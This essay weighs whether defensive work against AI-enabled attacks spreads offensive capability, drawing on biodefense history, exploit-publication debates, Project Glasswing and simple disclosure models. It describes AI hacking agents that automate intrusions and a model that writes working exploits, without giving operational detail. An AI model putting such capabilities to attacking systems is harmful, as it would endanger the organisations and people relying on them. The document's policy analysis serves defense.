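# Does Building Defenses Against Hostile AI Spread the Means of Attack?

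## What counts as defense, and how defensive work could spread attack

AI has given attackers new means, and people in many fields now work on ways to stop them. Software companies look for flaws in their own code before hackers' AI tools find them, laboratories train programs to recognize faked video, and armies build drones that bring down other drones. Much of this work starts from the attack itself. For example, a company may commission a penetration test, a simulated attack on its own computers that "uses the tools and techniques an adversary would employ" (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny 2024, *The New Bioweapons*). Banks regularly pay experts to break in and move money to unauthorized accounts. The testers end up with working methods that a thief could use. Researchers disagree about how often, and under what conditions, such work also equips attackers.

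Hostile AI here means any type of AI that people use to attack others. One example is a drone that uses AI to recognize a target and steer toward it with little or no help from a pilot. Defenders can use an interceptor drone to chase it down. Another example is an AI hacking agent, which is software in which a language model carries out steps of a computer intrusion. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Google's defenses against such agents include Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws so that programmers can fix them.

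Synthetic media are images, sound and video that AI generates. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which fraudsters in Hong Kong used them to impersonate a chief financial officer on a video call and took $25 million. The matching defense is a detector that flags generated video. AI help with weapons includes a chatbot that coaches a novice toward a biological agent. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out such help in testing. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports another possible countermeasure, tiered access to biological data, so that mostly legitimate scientists reach the datasets most open to misuse.

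A defensive countermeasure is any tool, technique or finding meant to prevent, detect or weaken an attack. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower term, "defensive technologies", for things that reduce the risk from a technology without modifying it. An interceptor drone fits that definition. Red teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses, fits it badly because it usually leads to changes in the system. This report still counts red teaming as a defensive countermeasure because it produces attacks.

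Offensive capability means the tools, knowledge, skills and people that an attack requires. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people or states that did not have it. A defender who works out a new attack and keeps it secret has created a capability without spreading it. A dual-use capability can serve both protection and attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) defines offensive and defensive applications by the purpose for which a system is "designed or utilized", so the same program can count as either, depending on who runs it.

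Researchers disagree about how far defense and attack overlap. Guo and colleagues list pairs of capabilities that they call equivalence classes, in which developing the defensive capability inherently helps attackers as well. Better penetration testing also makes for better-targeted attacks, software that installs patches automatically could install malware, and malware writers can practice against a good threat detector. But Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that the similarity is easy to overstate. Attackers don't break into a network by rewriting its code in a safer programming language or requiring a second login step, and weakening its encryption doesn't protect it. Much defensive work therefore raises no question of proliferation. The concern is with defensive work that consists of finding and testing ways to attack.

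### Tools, written knowledge and skill

Finished tools spread most easily, because software takes almost no effort to copy and people can use it without understanding it. Lohn describes thrill seekers with little technical sophistication who rely on publicly available hacking tools. Written knowledge, such as a description of a flaw, is as easy to copy, but the reader still has to turn it into something that works.

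Skill spreads slowly because people learn it by practice, and written instructions do not convey all of it. It also goes out of date. Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study, cited in Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), found that writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw, took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers stayed relevant for about three years. Murphy and Stone conclude that a shortage of trained people, not of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of cyberattacks. If they are right, a published description mostly helps people who are already skilled, while a finished tool helps unskilled people the most.

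AI blurs these distinctions. A language model that can find a flaw and write the exploit can do much of what used to take a trained person weeks, so anyone who obtains the model gains some of that person's skill.

### The worry in the International AI Safety Report 2026

Bengio and colleagues warn that because AI is dual use, building AI defenses against AI threats "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities". This could shift the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, in ways that are sometimes hard to predict. Their leading example is the search for software flaws, where a defender's tool may also help malicious people find and exploit a way in. They conclude that well-intentioned research on societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb and recover from harm, may make risks worse.

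Bengio and colleagues cite four works for the example of flaw-finding tools. The most direct support is Guo and colleagues' list of equivalence classes. Lohn is more hesitant. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, asked how AI would change each, and found no single answer. He calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain. The other two works propose more defense. Bradley and Sastry plan to have AI harden open-source code on a large scale, and Brundage's 2025 essay *Operation Patchlight* describes how advanced AI could give defenders the advantage in cybersecurity. On biology, Bengio and colleagues rely on a RAND paper that found offense already ahead and suggested that AI might tilt the balance further.

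Guo et al. and Lohn support this claim by reasoning about what attackers could do with a defender's tools, but neither counts the attackers who have done it. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but overlap between defensive and offensive tools does not by itself give attackers anything.

### Six routes, followed through one project

Defensive work could spread the means of attack in six ways. Defenders may publish their tools, or publish what they found with them. Someone may steal the work or leak it from inside. People trained in the work, and the companies that form around them, may carry that capability to new places. Attackers may adapt to the defense and become more capable as a result. Rival states may respond to the defense by building up their own means of attack.

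An AI tool for finding software flaws can illustrate all six. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to the language model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model searches the code for possible flaws, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute ran it against a simulated corporate network with no active defenders, and it completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records of software flaws to trace what followed the launch, chiefly by comparing the firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

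Publishing the tool would have meant posting the model for anyone to download. People with little training would then have had a ready-made attack tool, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn it. The company said at launch that it would not make the model generally available.

The findings did become public. When a firm fixes a flaw, it normally discloses it, and the entry in the international catalog lists the affected vendor, the severity and the type of weakness. Attackers read these entries, and Mosk cites an earlier estimate that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Users are often slow to install the fix. Murphy and Stone report that only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and Guo and colleagues give an average of 471 days for hospital systems.

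Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, which gave attackers much more to read, but Mosk found no sign that attackers benefited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws, so the drop doesn't show that attackers were worse off. The firmer result is that the additional disclosures brought no additional attacks within the period Mosk measured, which was one month in the main comparison, though a hospital that takes more than a year to patch stays exposed for far longer.

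Theft would give attackers more dangerous information than the published record does. Anthropic reported that within a month of the launch its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them not yet disclosed. A thief with that list would know of weaknesses that had no fix, and might get the exploits too. Lohn points out that insiders need little technical ability to do this kind of damage because they already have access. In June 2026 Anthropic extended the program to roughly 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, which protected more software but also increased the number of people who could leak.

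An engineer who has spent a year directing such a model learns which code to point it at and which of its reports to believe, and takes that skill to the next employer, or to a start-up that sells the service to whoever pays. Mosk's data give a hint of how readily skilled people move. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software, had no access to the model. After the project began, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier number. If the model had driven them out of paid defensive work, some might have sold their skills to attackers, but they were no less likely to stay active.

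Defensive work can lead attackers to adapt even if nothing leaves the project. A hacking group that finds fewer usable flaws in one firm's browser can turn to other software or to deceiving employees. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to answer better defenses with countermeasures built on the same AI. Mosk's main comparison offers limited reassurance because it tracks flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, so it would not show a group switching to deceiving their employees.

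Defensive work could also spread attack without a leak, by prompting rival states to build their own tools. The Glasswing model can be used for attack as well as defense, and a group of mostly American firms had it while companies under Chinese or Russian control could not get it. A government that saw this might well fund an equivalent and not confine it to defense, an instance of what students of international relations call the security dilemma. Mosk checked whether Chinese firms published fewer of their flaws after the launch and found that they published more. That is evidence about companies' disclosure habits, but it is weak evidence about what an intelligence service might be building.

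### The counterfactual test

Defensive work causes proliferation only to the extent that attackers would not have gained the capability as soon or as cheaply without it. If a criminal copies an exploit from a defender's report, but would have had an equally good one a week later at the same price, the report got it to him only a week sooner.

The test can be written as a subtraction. Let T₀ be the date on which attackers would have gained the capability without the defensive work, and C₀ what it would have cost them. Let T₁ and C₁ be the date and cost with the work. The work then gives attackers a head start of T₀ − T₁ and a saving of C₀ − C₁. Both can be zero even when attackers use the defender's material. They can also be negative. If defenders find a flaw and fix it everywhere before anyone attacks, for example, attackers may never gain the capability.

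Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to the release of AI models. They call it marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Mosk applies it to the benefits of defense, observing that a flaw is worth finding only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Finding a flaw that attackers were about to find anyway is therefore valuable, and publishing it helps them little. If they would never have found it, the discovery protects nobody, and publication can only help them. Both the benefit and the risk thus depend heavily on rediscovery, the chance that a second party independently finds the same flaw. Brundage expects a growing number of "AI eyes" to search open-source code for weaknesses and exploit some of them, which would bring T₀ closer whatever defenders do.

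The answer also depends on the attacker. A published tool may save an intelligence service with its own laboratory a few weeks, but it gives someone with no training a whole capability they would never have built, so an average of the two effects would misrepresent both.

Estimates of how much a defensive tool helps attackers also depend on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even when each looks acceptable compared with the last. If ten defensive tools each bring attackers forward by a month compared with what the previous tool had already made possible, every developer can truthfully say that their tool made only a month's difference, yet attackers are ten months ahead. Testing each project by itself will miss this, and testing the whole field requires estimating what attackers could have done if none of the work had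 taken place, which is much harder.

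## The argument that defensive work arms attackers, and the argument that it does not

Arms control specialists and biologists argued over this question as US biodefense grew after 2001. Computer security professionals argued over it in 2019, this time about hacking tools that researchers post publicly online. The disputes are similar enough that each side's argument can be given as one list of premises covering both, though few participants would accept every premise on their side's list.

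### The case that defensive work arms attackers

People who see a danger in defensive work reason roughly as follows:

1. To build a defense, somebody has to understand the attack in detail, and often has to build it.
2. What they build gets out, because they publish it, a thief steals it or someone they trained carries it off.
3. Attackers can use it before most defenders have the fix in place.
4. Most of those attackers could not have made it themselves.

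The fullest version of the argument in biology is in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), by Jonathan Tucker, a researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies. By then, annual US funding for civilian biodefense had grown more than eighteenfold in three years, to a requested $7.6 billion. Some of the work was what officials called science-based threat assessment, in which laboratories develop and study possible weapons to guide the development of drugs and vaccines. Officials argued that this would shorten the wait between the discovery of a new threat and a treatment for it.

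Tucker thought they were wrong for three reasons. First, as far as public information showed, terrorists' biological efforts were rudimentary and used only standard agents, so the laboratories were preparing for enemies far more skilled than the real ones. Second, an enemy's inventions are very hard to predict, partly because analysts assume the enemy would approach a technical problem as they would themselves, an error called mirror-imaging. Third, the work looks like weapons development to other governments, which may respond with programs of their own, and the new pathogens and know-how could be stolen.

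Mirror-imaging can spread weapons as well as waste effort, because defenders may build a weapon that no enemy would have thought of, and it would help attackers if it got out. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes a partial example from the 1940s, when American and British planners assumed that Germany was ahead of them in developing anthrax weapons. Germany turned out to have no such program, and the planners had built a larger and more sophisticated one than any enemy had.

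Others objected to particular plans. In *Biodefense crossing the line* (2004), Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel responded to a talk by the deputy director of the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a new federal center for studying biological threats. Leonard had led the American side in negotiating the treaty that bans biological weapons. One slide from the talk, given at a military workshop on pest control, summed up the center's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) that those words would describe an offensive program equally well.

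In computer security the complaint is narrower. Andrew Thompson, whose employer investigated break-ins, set off the 2019 dispute. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* quotes a post in which Thompson accepts that offensive tools can serve security but says that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". Thompson would let professionals keep building attacks but restrict who gets them, whereas Tucker wanted the laboratories to stop making new pathogens altogether.

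#### Testing the premises

The idea that defense requires offense goes back at least to 1942, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences thought it obvious that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". Okutani found a counterexample in the same wartime program, whose only successful vaccine protected against rinderpest, a cattle disease. American and Canadian scientists had developed the vaccine before anyone considered studying the virus as a weapon. But rinderpest was a natural disease that veterinarians already knew, so the case is weak evidence that defenders could do the same against a pathogen that an enemy has altered.

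Enemark shares Tucker's worries but calls most biodefense work clearly benign, including filters, detectors, decontamination and disease surveillance. He thinks the overlap begins when scientists prepare for a particular agent, because they then have to learn how it causes disease, escapes the immune system and resists drugs, as a weapon maker would. The premise is therefore stronger for knowing about an attack than for building one. Tucker relies on that distinction when he proposes to renounce the creation of more dangerous pathogens but let scientists, with the president's approval, test existing drugs and vaccines against a pathogen that another country had already engineered. Someone who thought every defense required building the attack would have to either accept the risk or give up defense.

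Leaks matter less to Thompson's argument than to Tucker's, because people who write hacking tools often post them on purpose. Tucker thought the main danger in biology was trusted insiders. A culture fits in a small vial, and background checks had failed to catch Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the listed pathogens. NBACC alone expected about 120 staff, more than 95 percent of whom would need top-secret clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). These figures show how many people could leak, but not how many do. Tucker's best example was the anthrax letters of 2001, a case that was still unsolved when he wrote.

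Attackers can be quick. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which attackers used published exploit code within 22 minutes. Few organizations could install a fix in that time, and many have nobody to install it. Miessler reproduces a 2018 survey figure that 35 percent of organizations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. In biology, both attackers and defenders are slower. A new drug may take years, but a thief with a stolen culture still has to grow it and spread it, which takes skill. Tucker's low opinion of terrorists weakens his argument here, since a group too unskilled to invent a weapon may also be too unskilled to use one. His argument is stronger for hostile governments, which have laboratories.

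In computer security, the argument depends mostly on the last premise. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) asks whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers use flaws "that they wouldn't otherwise be able to". Richard Bejtlich says in *Security community tools help intruders* that attackers often could not use these flaws without such tools. Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, argues that the most skilled groups are few and attack a limited range of targets, but that once a researcher posts a tool, every criminal has it and the researcher has paid the development costs.

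Bejtlich admits to a gap in his evidence. When a top group uses a public tool, investigators can't tell whether it has stopped using its own tool or never had one. But even a group that could have written the tool saves money by using the public one, and it becomes harder to identify because many others use the same tool.

### The case that it does not

Many computer security researchers belong to a tradition of full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw so that users can protect themselves and the maker comes under pressure to fix it. They share much of their reasoning with the authors of open penetration-testing tools and with scientists who defend biodefense research:

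1. Capable attackers already have the attack.
2. Nobody can fix what they have not seen.
3. One fix protects many people, while an attacker has to mount each attack anew.
4. Secrecy keeps defenders ignorant for longer than it keeps attackers ignorant.

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, start from the second of these. Governments have to decide which biological threats deserve money, but the assessments that guide them are often late or unclear, and advances in biology keep adding new threats. Petro and Carus want laboratory data to establish which hazards are real, and they welcome the Department of Homeland Security's program to produce it. This partly answers Tucker's point about mirror-imaging, because an experiment can show that a feared weapon would not work, and officials can then stop preparing for it. But the Congressional Research Service quotes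 them as saying that such a program "will likely require strict administrative guidelines and procedures".

Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues (2008), in *Biodefense Research*, make a broader defense. They wrote after investigators had accused a government scientist of sending the anthrax letters, and they feared that harsh new rules would cripple American science. They argue that biodefense research has trained people and built laboratories that help against all infectious diseases. Studies of how anthrax toxin works have also suggested treatments for cancer. They accept that a determined person could misuse the research, but say that "the risk is greater from outside a laboratory". They give no figures for this. Even if they are right, comparing the two risks doesn't answer Tucker's question, which is how much the laboratories add to whatever danger exists outside them. The medical benefits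 are a reason to tolerate some added risk, but they don't reduce it.

#### Testing the premises

Penetration testers commonly say that they only recreate what the best attackers can already do. Sometimes this is true. The notes to *Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), a podcast episode with the founder of the security firm TrustedSec, mention that the firm released exploit code for one widely discussed flaw after another group had published its own. Bejtlich replies that public researchers now match or surpass many top groups, so they must sometimes develop techniques first. Even if every intelligence service already had these capabilities, releasing the tools could still help criminals who can download a tool but not write one.

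The claim that nobody can fix what they have not seen is harder to dispute. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hacking as a way to disprove a company's claim that its product is secure, by breaking into it. Kennedy's notes add that defenders can study a released tool and set up their monitoring systems to detect it.

But discovering a possible attack does not guarantee a defense against it. The United States studied biological weapons from 1942 to 1969 and ran hundreds of tests, some of which showed how vulnerable its cities were. It used the knowledge mainly to build weapons. When the program ended, the country had an arsenal but no emergency preparations for civilians and, by Okutani's account, only two vaccines that scientists considered both safe and effective against the various forms of the diseases they targeted.

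The premise also gives no point at which researchers know enough about a threat. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, NBACC bases its research agenda mainly on gaps in a regular assessment of bioterrorism risk. A risk model can always take more data, but Okutani doubts that the models of disease were good enough to benefit from ever more precise figures for lethal doses. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, later took on a project to help the program decide when it knew enough about a threat to stop, partly to avoid creating new dangers unnecessarily. The people who ran the program evidently took part of Tucker's objection seriously.

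The claim that one fix protects many assumes that people install it. Nexus Decode's *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post that answers Thompson point by point, argues that a tool is only a capability and that an attacker still has to find an insecure system to use it on. Defenders can make such systems rare. But exploit code is as easy to copy as the patch, and an attacker can aim it at thousands of systems automatically, while each owner has to install the patch separately. For software, then, either attackers or defenders can have the advantage, depending mostly on how many owners install the patch.

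Nexus Decode cites the Shadow Brokers affair as evidence on secrecy, in which a group published secret hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. According to the post, the exposure helped people fix several flaws and identify the tools' traces, and the world became more secure afterward. However, the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread using one of the published exploits. Organizations that had installed the patch were safe from it, but those that had not were worse off than if the tools had stayed secret, at least until somebody else found the flaw.

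### How exploit writers divide

Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 people from five continents who write proof-of-concept exploits, code that shows a software flaw is real by making use of it. They included penetration testers, consultants and independent researchers. One compared an exploit to a knife, which a person can use to feed a family or to kill someone. Al Alsadi and colleagues interpreted this as shifting responsibility to the user. The comparison is a weak argument about proliferation, because a morally neutral tool can still leave more people able to do harm.

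Another participant had helped write a full exploit that, he said, "ended up in the wrong hands". Several organizations suffered, and he then distanced himself from the work. A third had told an online community about a limited flaw he had found on a Microsoft site. By his account, an anonymous member who already had the skill to build on this hint turned it into something more powerful, knocked servers offline for two or three minutes and then refused to share the code.

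Much of the disagreement among the sixteen was about when to publish and whom to trust. One publishes only after users have had ample time to update. Another holds back a fully working exploit for a year or two. One rarely gives real code even to the companies whose products he tests, because he has heard of submissions turning up online a few days later. Another trusts only his national coordination center.

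Experience with manufacturers changed people's positions, and Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer's responsiveness is the biggest factor in whether a researcher publishes. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and put his script on the web. He said a patch arrived three days later. His account illustrates the argument for full disclosure, although for those three days attackers had the script and users had no fix. The study shows what positions exist and why people change them, but it can't show how common each one is, because it had only 16 volunteers, found largely through professional contacts.

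### What each side says to the other's best premise

Those who worry that defensive work arms attackers argue that only the people who make a fix need to see the flaw, in response to the claim that nobody can fix what they have not seen. Okutani gives an example from NBACC, whose researchers found a threat to the US water supply that could be removed by changing certain standards, such as a temperature setting. They told the responsible department, which issued the new standard without explaining why. This protected defenders everywhere without revealing the threat to attackers.

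Software makers have a harder time keeping a flaw secret, because the fix itself reveals it. One of Al Alsadi and colleagues' participants described comparing the old and new versions of a program, identifying the flaw from the changed lines, and writing an exploit for the old version. Skilled attackers can therefore learn about a flaw from a silent patch, while ordinary users have no reason to hurry to install the patch. The argument for full disclosure is strongest here, and it does not apply to a water standard.

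Tucker's second answer is to build defenses that don't depend on knowing the attack. He recommends drugs that work against many agents, and the capacity to identify a new pathogen and produce a treatment in weeks or months. An opinion article in The New York Times (2008) supports him, observing that most research on broad diagnostics, vaccines and treatments does not require the deadly agents until the final stages. This approach would leave less for anyone to steal. But it also gives up the head start that threat assessment is supposed to provide, so people would go without a specific treatment in the first weeks of an attack.

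The other side replies that a public tool is a poor weapon, even if most attackers could not have made it themselves. Nexus Decode argues that everyone can study such a tool, so defensive software learns to recognize it, and an attacker who uses it saves development work but is more likely to be caught. If researchers stopped publishing, attackers would write private tools that no defender had seen.

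daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blogger who sides with Thompson, considers this the best objection he has met, and concedes that criminals would build their own tools. But they would have to pay for them out of finite resources, and would have less left for attacks. This fits Murphy and Stone's conclusion that a shortage of skilled people has kept the number of attacks down. He also doubts that most organizations can do anything with the knowledge a public tool gives them, since in his experience the vast majority barely manage basic security. Bejtlich is blunter. In a comment on the newsletter Venture in Security he says that offensive tools benefit only a "security one percent" and are a net negative for everyone together.

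Miessler sensibly favors releasing more tools that defenders can learn from to improve, but he is willing to discuss controls when a tool is so good that no defense works or when its victims have no one to build a defense. On his account, Bejtlich and the tool authors may both be describing what they see, because the same tool can help a bank with a security team and ruin a small town's network.

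### The facts on which the two views part

A simplified sum shows how far the quarrel over publication depends on facts. Suppose a defender finds one flaw. Let r be the chance that attackers would find it by themselves while everyone was still exposed, and u the chance that they use it once the defender has published it. Let f be the share of systems whose owners install the fix before the attack arrives. If an attack on every system would do harm H, then silence costs rH on average and publication costs u(1 − f)H. Publication does less harm when

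u(1 − f) < r.

If attackers use half of what defenders publish and would have found a tenth of it anyway, more than 80 percent of owners must install the fix for publication to reduce harm. If attackers would have found 40 percent of it anyway, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Two people with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they assume different rates of rediscovery, or because one is thinking of banks and the other of hospitals, which may install fixes at different rates. How often attackers use what researchers release matters just as much. The calculation treats all attackers alike and assumes that unpublished findings never leak.

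A high leak rate can support either side, depending on the decision. It is a reason not to create a new pathogen, but it is a reason to publish a software flaw that someone has already found, because thieves may get the finding anyway and users might as well have the fix.

The sum also omits both how much attackers offset a fix by adapting to it and Tucker's security dilemma, in which foreign governments may respond to defensive work with programs of their own. That response depends on the governments' decisions, so counting stolen vials or copied tools cannot determine whether it happens.

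Much of the dispute over publishing attacks would disappear if defenders could share them only with each other. Thompson's position depends on this being at least partly possible. daniel-infosec compares it to medicine, where some drugs are sold freely and others need a prescription. Nexus Decode replies that most servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool whose maker vets its buyers, use pirated copies. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* (2025) reports that criminals were using Shellter, another tool for penetration testers, by late April 2025, although its makers also vet their customers. These cases show that vetting sometimes fails, but judging whether it is worthwhile would also require knowing how many attackers it kept out.

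## The view that the balance differs by field and by who gets the results

Some researchers reject both arguments as general rules. They think defensive work arms attackers in some fields but not others, for reasons often identifiable in advance, and that the people doing the work can influence its effect.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most detailed account of why the balance differs. It examines when publishing research makes misuse more likely and when it helps people prevent it. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a researcher could accept that a paper harms security and still have good reason to publish it.

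### What decides who benefits

The first, counterfactual test is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it, and then all of them would publish. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This partly addresses the problem of ten tools that each speed attackers up by only a month.

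Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If a technology can be misused in only one obvious way, they learn nothing from a warning about it, but a warning about one hidden weakness among many can be valuable. Large companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who may well reach a result before attackers do and so gain little from reading it.

Each side also has to understand and apply the knowledge. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Knowledge can also help one side more than the other. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a better bunker.

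The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what researchers release. A rare scientific insight helps even quite advanced groups. Working code and other finished tools mostly help less skilled people. A trained AI model helps people who could not afford to train one. Researchers can influence who benefits by publishing an insight without the code, or by giving defenders their tools first. They can't control it fully, because when a paper comes without code, other people often write it.

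The remaining factors are whether a weakness can be fixed and how quickly the fix reaches everyone who needs it. Publication can draw more people into looking for a fix, but their effort is wasted if none exists. Some weaknesses disappear after a superficial change, while others are part of a system's basic design. Even a good fix can spread slowly if it has to be installed in many places, as when someone must fit a new lock to each door, whereas a company can correct its own website at once.

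### Why computer security's norms do not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute among AI researchers in 2019. OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker before they tell the public. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders had to study the threat and that malicious people would easily build their own.

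Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software, for two reasons. Software flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers would probably find them anyway. And the maker can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that only replacing the whole system would fully solve the problem, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Their criticism had some merit, because burglars could use the method right away while building owners would have to pay for new locks. An army has even less reason to be open. The legal scholar Peter Swire observed that militaries are unlikely to publish the locations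 of their land mines, since they would learn little from outsiders by doing so.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They give reasons but no measurements. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits how people deal with each other, which is harder to change than code.

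### A flaw that an update repairs, and two that no update repairs

The difference is easiest to see by scoring three weaknesses on each factor: a flaw in software, a gap in human immunity that a new virus could exploit, and people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. "For" means the factor favors publishing what defenders know about the weakness, and "against" means it favors withholding it.

| Factor | Software flaw | Gap in human immunity | Trust in a familiar voice |
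|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | For: many people search, and flaws are plentiful | Against: few groups could discover it | Mixed: some states could build the tools, most fraudsters could not |
| Who can absorb and apply it? | Against: almost anyone can run a finished exploit | For: attackers need laboratory skill | Against: almost anyone can use a finished voice generator |
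| How much effort goes into a fix? | For: one maker is responsible | Mixed: large budgets, but years of work | Mixed: large companies invest, but nobody is responsible for the whole problem |
| Does a fix exist? | For: usually, within weeks | Against: sometimes there is none | Against: only partial ones |
| How cheaply does the fix spread? | For: by automatic update | Against: one patient at a time | Against: one person's habits at a time |

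Shevlane and Dafoe supply most of the reasoning for software. They treat immunity and trust more briefly, so those scores are rougher.

There is still no vaccine against HIV, and better AI might not close such gaps in immunity. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which may still not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. In that case, responsible developers would gain little from a head start.

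In the example for trust, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People treat a voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. A program might recognize the fake, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging some ordinary conversations. Warning the public is cheaper, but it may make people distrust true information too.

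The scores do not count equally. In the earlier sum, publication does less harm than silence when u(1 − f) < r. If no fix exists, f is zero, so publication does less harm only if attackers are less likely to use a published flaw (u) than to find it themselves (r). That is impossible, because anyone who would have found the flaw can also use the published version. Publishing a weakness that nobody can do anything about therefore does at least as much harm as silence, however well it scores on the other factors. Simple precautions, such as hanging up and calling the executive back on a known number, count as a partial fix and can make publication less harmful than silence.

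The software column also describes a well-run system. For a hospital that takes more than a year to patch, the last row changes from "for" to "against", although the flaw is the same. Drawing on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that the balance between attack and defense in general depends on what it costs an organization to build and manage its capability, and that these costs differ between organizations.

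AI may also be weakening the claim in the row on effort. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), language models can in seconds write plausible but false reports of flaws, which experts then spend hours or days checking. Attackers could also trick overworked programmers into accepting a patch that hides a new flaw. According to research the paper cites, such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it.

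### What changes when both sides invest more

The balance can also change within one field as both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled this for secret software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes what it finds, so on average the attacker is left with

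A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a program with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker is left with 0.9 on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. At eight each the number falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they tend to find different flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found.

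The formula also implies that a leaked tool does the most damage when the defender has found few of the flaws. If the leak lets attackers find one more flaw, they gain 0.9 usable flaws on average when the defender has found one of the ten, but only 0.2 when the defender has found eight. This is an argument for letting defenders search first, as Project Glasswing did.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides use similar automated tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, so it overstates the security of organizations that are slow to patch. Murphy and Stone add that the later, defensive phase arrives only if companies invest in defense. It is also hard to tell which phase a real program is in,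 because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

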